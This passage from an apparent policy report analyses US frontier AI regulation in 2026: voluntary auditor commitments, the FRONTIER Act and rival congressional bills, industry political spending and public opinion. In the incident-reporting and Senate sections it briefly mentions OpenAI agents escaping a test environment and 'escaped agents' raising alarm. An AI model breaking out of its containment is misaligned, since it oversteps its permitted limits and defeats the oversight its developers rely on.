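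This request may cover events that the state laws mostly miss, such as bogus visa applications that injure nobody. But California can fine a large developer that hides a reportable incident, and the force has announced no comparable penalty.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the companies. The White House listed Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board committee is the loosest, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

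Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, before anyone had examined its controls. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. As of 6 December, there was no public sign that any signatory had appointed an auditor because of the accord, so the only evidence of implementation is promised dates. There is also no public record of any developer giving the government a model under the August framework.

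### Speed, secrecy and the place of law

Voluntary arrangements are quicker to agree than statutes. Officials finished the testing framework within about 60 days of the order, and the accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. The companies may not act as quickly as they agreed, but if they meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them. That matters if Amodei is right that the worst risks may be months away.

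Supporters can also argue that the voluntary arrangements are more flexible than the state laws. The NSA can change its tests as soon as models acquire a new skill, whereas the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations stays in place until someone formally amends it. But a company can withdraw from the voluntary arrangements just as easily, and a president can end them.

The government's classified expertise is a better argument for involving it in testing than for making the tests voluntary. The NSA knows about methods of attack that a private auditor may never see, and developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have not read. Congress could keep both advantages by making the same classified tests compulsory. By leaving participation voluntary, the president avoided the legal doubts that had surrounded Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

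Voluntary terms also leave officials less constrained. Under a published statute, a company knows what the government may demand and can challenge an unfair decision in court. The June order creates no enforceable rights, and the framework's terms are secret. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no evidence that officials have used the framework this way. But the administration had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February, so the company had reason to wonder how freely it could refuse.

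The main objection to these arrangements is that they take the place of law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the incidents, and on the day of the signing a frontier AI bill failed to advance in the Senate. It is hard to prove that the accord displaced a law, because Congress had not passed one in the previous three years. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that two weeks after the signing, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

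The accord could also help legislators. It acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and California did much the same when it based SB 53 on safety frameworks that companies had written voluntarily. Congress could already copy the four layers into a bill, but it cannot copy the testing framework while the text is secret. The 28 organisations gave this as one reason for publishing it.

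## The frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026

While the White House relied on voluntary arrangements, members of both parties in Congress were drafting binding rules. Neither chamber had passed a frontier AI bill by early December 2026, but several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, a power no state has enacted.

In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems, including their potential to become superintelligent. Their bill also called for a plan within 360 days for permanent federal oversight, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Interest grew after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) saw a "remarkable shift"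 in the debate.

### The House draft of 4 June

Two days after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad package that also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

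The frontier provisions would have made CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent by statute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would have had to publish safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI licensed. Each violation could have cost $1 million. In return, the draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

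Industry critics of the draft disliked what one called an "aggressive auditing regime", while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that, a week after the draft's release, Anthropic urged Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

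### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which dealt only with frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
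| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

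The spending test would cover some companies that avoid most duties under the state laws because their annual revenue is $500 million or less. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that had spent $1 billion on AI and sold $60 million of products over three years would need a safety framework, but a startup with no sales would not need one even if it had spent $5 billion. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a small model found to be dangerous would stay outside the law. Governor Newsom had similarly objected that SB 1047 overlooked dangerous small models.

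Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is similar to the state laws. Its audit clause repeats Illinois's almost word for word, and its registration duty resembles New York's, though the fine for operating without registering is $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. But the bill goes further than the state laws in several ways.

One is incident reporting. In the state laws, stolen model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if somebody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The sponsors also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' escape from a test environment that summer.

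The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose content the states leave to developers. These requirements could prevent a company from replacing a firm promise with a vague one. But the bill gives little detail on how demanding the minimum must be, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who sets it.

The FRONTIER Act would also allow heavier fines, because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If the developer with $2 billion in annual revenue launched a model without the two months of safeguards its framework promises, California could seek $1 million. The maximum under the FRONTIER Act could reach $60 million over 60 days, although the company would take in about $330 million in that time.

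### How licensed verification would work

An auditor under the bill checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, has the harder job of deciding whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The process would run as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it would get a developer to correct problems. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
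2. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
4. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
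5. The Under Secretary revokes the licence if models the verifier approved fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will cause $2 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

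0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion,

so on a simple reading the model passes, despite a one in a hundred chance of an enormous disaster. The bill does not explain how to weigh deaths against economic gains, or whether the people at risk have to share in the benefits. Even so, the state laws contain no such standard.

Supporters like the scheme's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the sponsors for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, liked the idea of competing verifiers that improve their methods and can lose their licences.

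Competition could also lower standards, since a developer chooses and pays its verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, and the threat of licence revocation. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence before a disaster occurred, but would need staff who could notice that an approved model was unsafe.

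### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington.

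A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, or about $5.5 million a day, the maximum fine would exceed its revenue. A developer with $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, might be able to afford the fine, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

How often officials could use this power depends on the bill's odd definition of an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so an official could argue that a model able to guide a novice through making a virus poses a present risk on the day of its release, even if nobody has tried to make one. The developer would reply that this interpretation makes the word "imminent" redundant. A court would have to decide, probably within days of the model's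 release.

The emergency power would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The current uncertainty about federal authority is a reason to want such a rule. In June, Shivaram (2026) reported in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that there was widespread confusion about what legal authority the administration had to suspend AI technology.

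### What the states would lose

The July bill narrowed the preemption in the June draft. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those on negligence. They could not impose their own requirements that developers be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's summary describes these obligations as "new", but it lists laws that states had already enacted as the clause's targets, namely SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June preemption would have ended after three years.

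Because the bill repeats most of the state duties, losing the existing state laws would matter less than it would have under the 2025 moratorium. The larger loss would be the stricter laws that states might otherwise pass later. State attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law, but state legislatures could not add to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation, whereas California and Illinois both protect them.

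Timing is another problem. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so if the preemption took effect at once, Californians could lose SB 53 up to a year before the federal duty replaced it. Verification would start even later. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first licence at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier, and its first report might not appear until mid-2029.

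### Two proposals on 19 November

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws in place and add a direct power to order corrections. The July bill gives the Secretary an emergency power for imminent dangers, but it relies on later regulations to set when a developer must correct a serious problem that is not yet an emergency. The new power would cover those problems.

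On the same day, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said outsiders would check companies' work. Jacobs said the bill was "a floor – not a ceiling" and that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Her position is close to Toner and McCauley's argument for regulation.

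Maloy's support suggests that preemption divides the parties less neatly than it appeared to in the fights of 2025. She wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, and several Republican opponents of the moratorium had given similar reasons. The election may also have mattered, because Democrats who expected to control both chambers in January had less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes. But the SAFE AI Act was not yet a bill. Beyer and his colleagues had agreed on its aims and were still asking experts for advice on the text.

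### The Senate talks

In September, the bill most likely to become law was a draft from three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that insiders saw it as the only proposal with a chance of becoming law before 2027. A resigning Anthropic researcher had just alarmed some legislators by warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

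The senators did not publish their text. Stan (2026) described it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. By this account, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

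The duty of care and the power to stop unsafe releases were strong terms. Both had been central to SB 1047, and Cruz's fellow Republicans in Washington would hardly have considered them two years earlier. Cruz himself had written the Senate version of the 2025 moratorium. In public, however, he described the bill as addressing biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out the cyberattacks and escaped agents that had caused much of the recent alarm.

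According to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Cruz had hoped to hold a 29 July markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. He cancelled a session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. When the talks resumed, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made her concerns public on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the dispute as being over how far the legislation should go.

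By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Neither he nor Klobuchar wanted to abandon the bill.

The three senators seem to have come close again in October. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that they had been nearly ready to propose a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic held up the agreement, but it fits what the company was asking for elsewhere.

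### Warner's bill and unanimous consent

In July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a simpler measure, a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Developers would have had to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the agency could not have withheld approval or made a company fix any problems it found. Trump's June order allows up to 30 days' access, but only if the developer offers it.

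Warner later sought 45 days' access and asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without the usual debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, so the bill did not pass.

After an objection, a bill's sponsor can still seek a committee vote or ask the majority leader for floor time, although both are difficult without the majority's help. One senator's objection also doesn't show how the other 99 would have voted. Senators often request unanimous consent knowing that someone will object, to put the opponent's name on record. Cruz was negotiating a bill with a stronger power to stop releases when he objected, so his objection is poor evidence that he opposed all binding rules.

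### The proposals compared

Warner's bill gives officials information without a power to act on it. The three proposals below would all let the government stop a model.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and, for the largest developers, licensed verification | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and outside checks | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks |
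| Power to stop a release | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk; Trahan's revisions add corrective orders | Emergency power for serious and immediate danger | Power to block models judged unsafe; its extent was still under discussion |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Federal government | Federal government; the Commerce Department would reportedly seek injunctions |
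| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties | Text unpublished |
| Effect on state law | Displaces state frontier laws; Trahan's revisions keep stricter ones | Federal floor | Overrides state AI laws |

Some Democrats and their allies wanted more. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed a new federal agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October that Cantwell had published her own framework for catastrophic risk on the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

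### What stood in the way

The duties that California, New York and Illinois had already enacted drew little open disagreement. Most federal proposals include some form of reporting or outside checking, and sponsors from both parties support them. The disputes were mainly about who would hold power over developers.

Preemption was the oldest of these issues, and the arguments had changed little since 2025. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected to a patchwork of state standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Safety groups feared a weak federal law. The November proposals resolve this in the states' favour, which removes the main thing that opponents of state regulation would gain from a deal.

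The senators also had to decide who would test models and who could block their release. Officials would need staff and access to unreleased models to run the tests, while using private verifiers would make the government depend on companies that developers pay. The power to block releases would belong to whichever administration was in office. Democrats who wanted strict oversight were therefore considering giving that power to Trump's Commerce Department, which may have made some of them more cautious.

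Trump was another obstacle. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation. Republican leaders had little reason to use floor time on a bill he might veto, and little of that time remained before the election. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

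### What developers and their employees requested

Several developers were publicly asking for legislation by then. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in September that Congress should act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". This was consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, which was based partly on a preference for federal rules.

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More signed later. The signatories were worried about AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces the next systems. None of the proposals in the table would create such tools, though the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could suspend the development or internal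 use of a particular model.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but under his proposal developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait addresses a danger that release rules don't cover, since a company can use a new model for research without releasing it.

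His company's earlier proposal had been less demanding. On 16 October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) described after Politico first reported it. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and a judge in Washington agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that the episode put the company on the defensive.

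The FRONTIER Act and the state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way as that draft, so its numbers were not unusually high. The larger difference was that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use until the government had persuaded a judge. Anthropic had reason to distrust officials who had threatened it with the Defense Production Act in February, but a court case could take longer than an emergency allowed.

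### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in its December article "AI leaders beg" that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. For example, large companies may ask for expensive requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford.

One way to test the charge is to ask how much each proposal would burden Anthropic. As with SB 53, compulsory risk assessments and outside testing would mainly burden rivals that do less than Anthropic already does, so this part of the plan serves Anthropic's interests. But it would not necessarily keep out small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need an audit only after spending $1 billion on AI in three years, and the cost of an audit is unlikely to decide whether such a company survives.

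The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. A developer that produced a much stronger model twice a year would spend 120 to 180 days a year unable to use its newest model to build the next. The rule would bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic. Companies further behind could use the time to catch up, as could Chinese developers, which American law would not cover. Anthropic might still benefit if it feared that a rival was about to automate research faster, but it would give up a large and certain advantage to guard against a possible loss.

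The charge does not fit the employees' letter well either. Many people at AI companies own shares in their employers, and slower development would probably make those shares less valuable.

Sacks would have had a better case against the October draft. It would have made the government go through a judge to act against Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic reportedly resisted a stronger injunction power in the Senate talks at about the same time. Companies can capture regulation by keeping it weak as well as by making it expensive for others. The 2025 moratorium on state laws, which Microsoft and Meta wanted and Sacks supported, is an even clearer example of keeping regulation weak.

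Amodei's proposals may still be unwise. A company can sincerely want a badly designed rule, and a company that helps write a law will know the law's weak points better than the officials who enforce it. Congress therefore has reason to seek advice from people who do not work for developers, as Trahan and Obernolte did between June and July.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| Proposal | Status in early December |
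|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Before two House committees since 23 July |
| Trahan's revisions | Released on 19 November; not part of the bill as introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Not introduced; on hold when last reported in October |
| Warner's access bill | Cruz blocked its passage by unanimous consent |
| Cantwell's framework | Published in October |

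The lame-duck markup that Cruz mentioned does not appear to have taken place. Any bill that has not passed expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over in committee. Democrats will then set the agenda, and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and a way past Trump's veto.

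## Company political spending and public opinion

AI companies and their investors spent heavily in 2026 to influence who would be elected to the next Congress, which will take up these bills. This is a problem for anyone who would rather rely on law than on companies' promises, because if investors can press a developer to abandon its own safety rules, they may also be able to choose the people who write the laws.

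Political spending can influence legislation even when it doesn't change who wins an election. A donor can help elect friendly candidates, or spend so much against one unfriendly legislator that others avoid the subject. Intimidation is harder to detect because the intimidated legislators don't introduce bills.

### The committees and what they want

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is less than the cost of the cheapest training run SB 1047 would have covered, so a frontier developer could afford to spend far more on politics.

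Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Federal filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through the committee Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) names Innovation Council Action as a newer group with the same central demand.

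Meta set up its own committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour the industry. The $79 million total excludes state races, although states have passed every frontier AI statute. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found groups on both sides of the regulation debate active in state races.

The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and the super PACs Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. By the end of June the nonprofit claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

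Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either gift to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that neither organisation disclosed this restriction at first, while prominent news articles said the money would fund super PACs. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education and free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

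When it announced the second gift, Anthropic repeated its call for mandatory testing and government authority to block dangerous models. It also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would hurt its Chinese competitors.

People and companies with a stake in frontier AI funded both sides. By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A divided industry is less able to dictate the law, but the division also leaves supporters of regulation partly dependent on a developer whose interests may change.

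### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler in the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

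Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of Public First's spending for him range from about $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* to about $15 million in Sataua's article. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million includes spending by other groups that supported AI safety. Outside spending on all the candidates passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

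The advertisements had little to do with the RAISE Act's requirements. Fortune (2026) described a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five advertisements were about Bores. Think Big's advertisement claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. In one, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC with money from "Trump's megadonors", and the other presented Bores as a champion of the working class. Leading the Future presumably saw little to gain from telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores wanted to regulate AI companies.

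Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, on 23 June, with 34 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 per cent. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* lists Governor Hochul, Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg among Lasher's supporters. Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him.

Leading the Future helped to defeat its chosen target but did not gain a more sympathetic member of Congress, because the winner, Lasher, also wanted to regulate AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

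Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin thought the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. That is plausible, but Calvin supports AI regulation, and Bores also had more than $13 million of advertising supporting him. Rogelberg noted that Lasher had been expected to win anyway. A single race is not enough evidence to separate the effects of the attacks, the support, the endorsements and the candidates themselves.

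The result also does not show whether the campaign intimidated other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to politicians, and a state legislator with no rich allies might well take $8 million of attacks as a warning. Still, the Illinois House passed its audit law 110 to 0 in May, at least three months after the campaign against Bores began. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticised AI money in his state Senate campaign and won. These cases are evidence against a general fear of regulating AI, though legislators may still avoid stricter measures such as release bans.

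### The November midterms

After the New York primary the committees became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. By late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank on the 26th.

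The table shows how candidates fared in some of the closer races. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the amounts were for the primaries.

| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied committee | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
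| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
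| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

A committee's overall win rate would make it look more successful than its record in competitive races does. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that committees can spend small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and improves the committee's record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI committees, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

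The national swing to the Democrats seems to have mattered more than candidates' positions on AI. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, and Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent less than $200,000 each. The AI committees' losses therefore do not prove that people voted against candidates because of AI money.

South Carolina is the best evidence that industry support could hurt a candidate. Graham had said in a debate that the country needed data centres, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, quotes an attack advertisement saying data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7 in a strongly Republican state. Voters also rejected data centres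 in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

People can oppose data centres without supporting a frontier AI law. They object to the electricity and water that data centres use, or to the effect on their neighbourhood. A legislator could satisfy them by changing planning rules or electricity prices, without requiring developers to test their models. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres, rather than fear of catastrophic risk, with helping Democrats.

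The change of party control matters more for AI legislation than the networks' individual wins and losses do. Leading the Future needs Congress to pass a national standard, and Democrats have less reason than Republicans to pass one that overrides state laws. Sam Altman had acknowledged in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In July and August 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 adults about pausing work on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven per cent supported a pause, 16 per cent opposed it and 17 per cent were unsure. The question attributed the proposal to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks,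 such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead, so it probably encouraged people to agree.

In January 2024, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* found 47 per cent for slowing down and 24 per cent for speeding up. The question told people that faster development could improve lives and make the economy richer, and that slower development could reduce safety risks. In September 2026, Verasight found that 63 per cent wanted AI to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a similar result from an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

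Questions about AI as a whole divide people more evenly. In May 2026 Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* asked 1,000 adults whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks". Thirty-five per cent agreed, 37 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent did neither. Two months earlier, an NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg found that 57 per cent of voters believed the risks were greater. Verasight's neutral option probably explains part of the gap.

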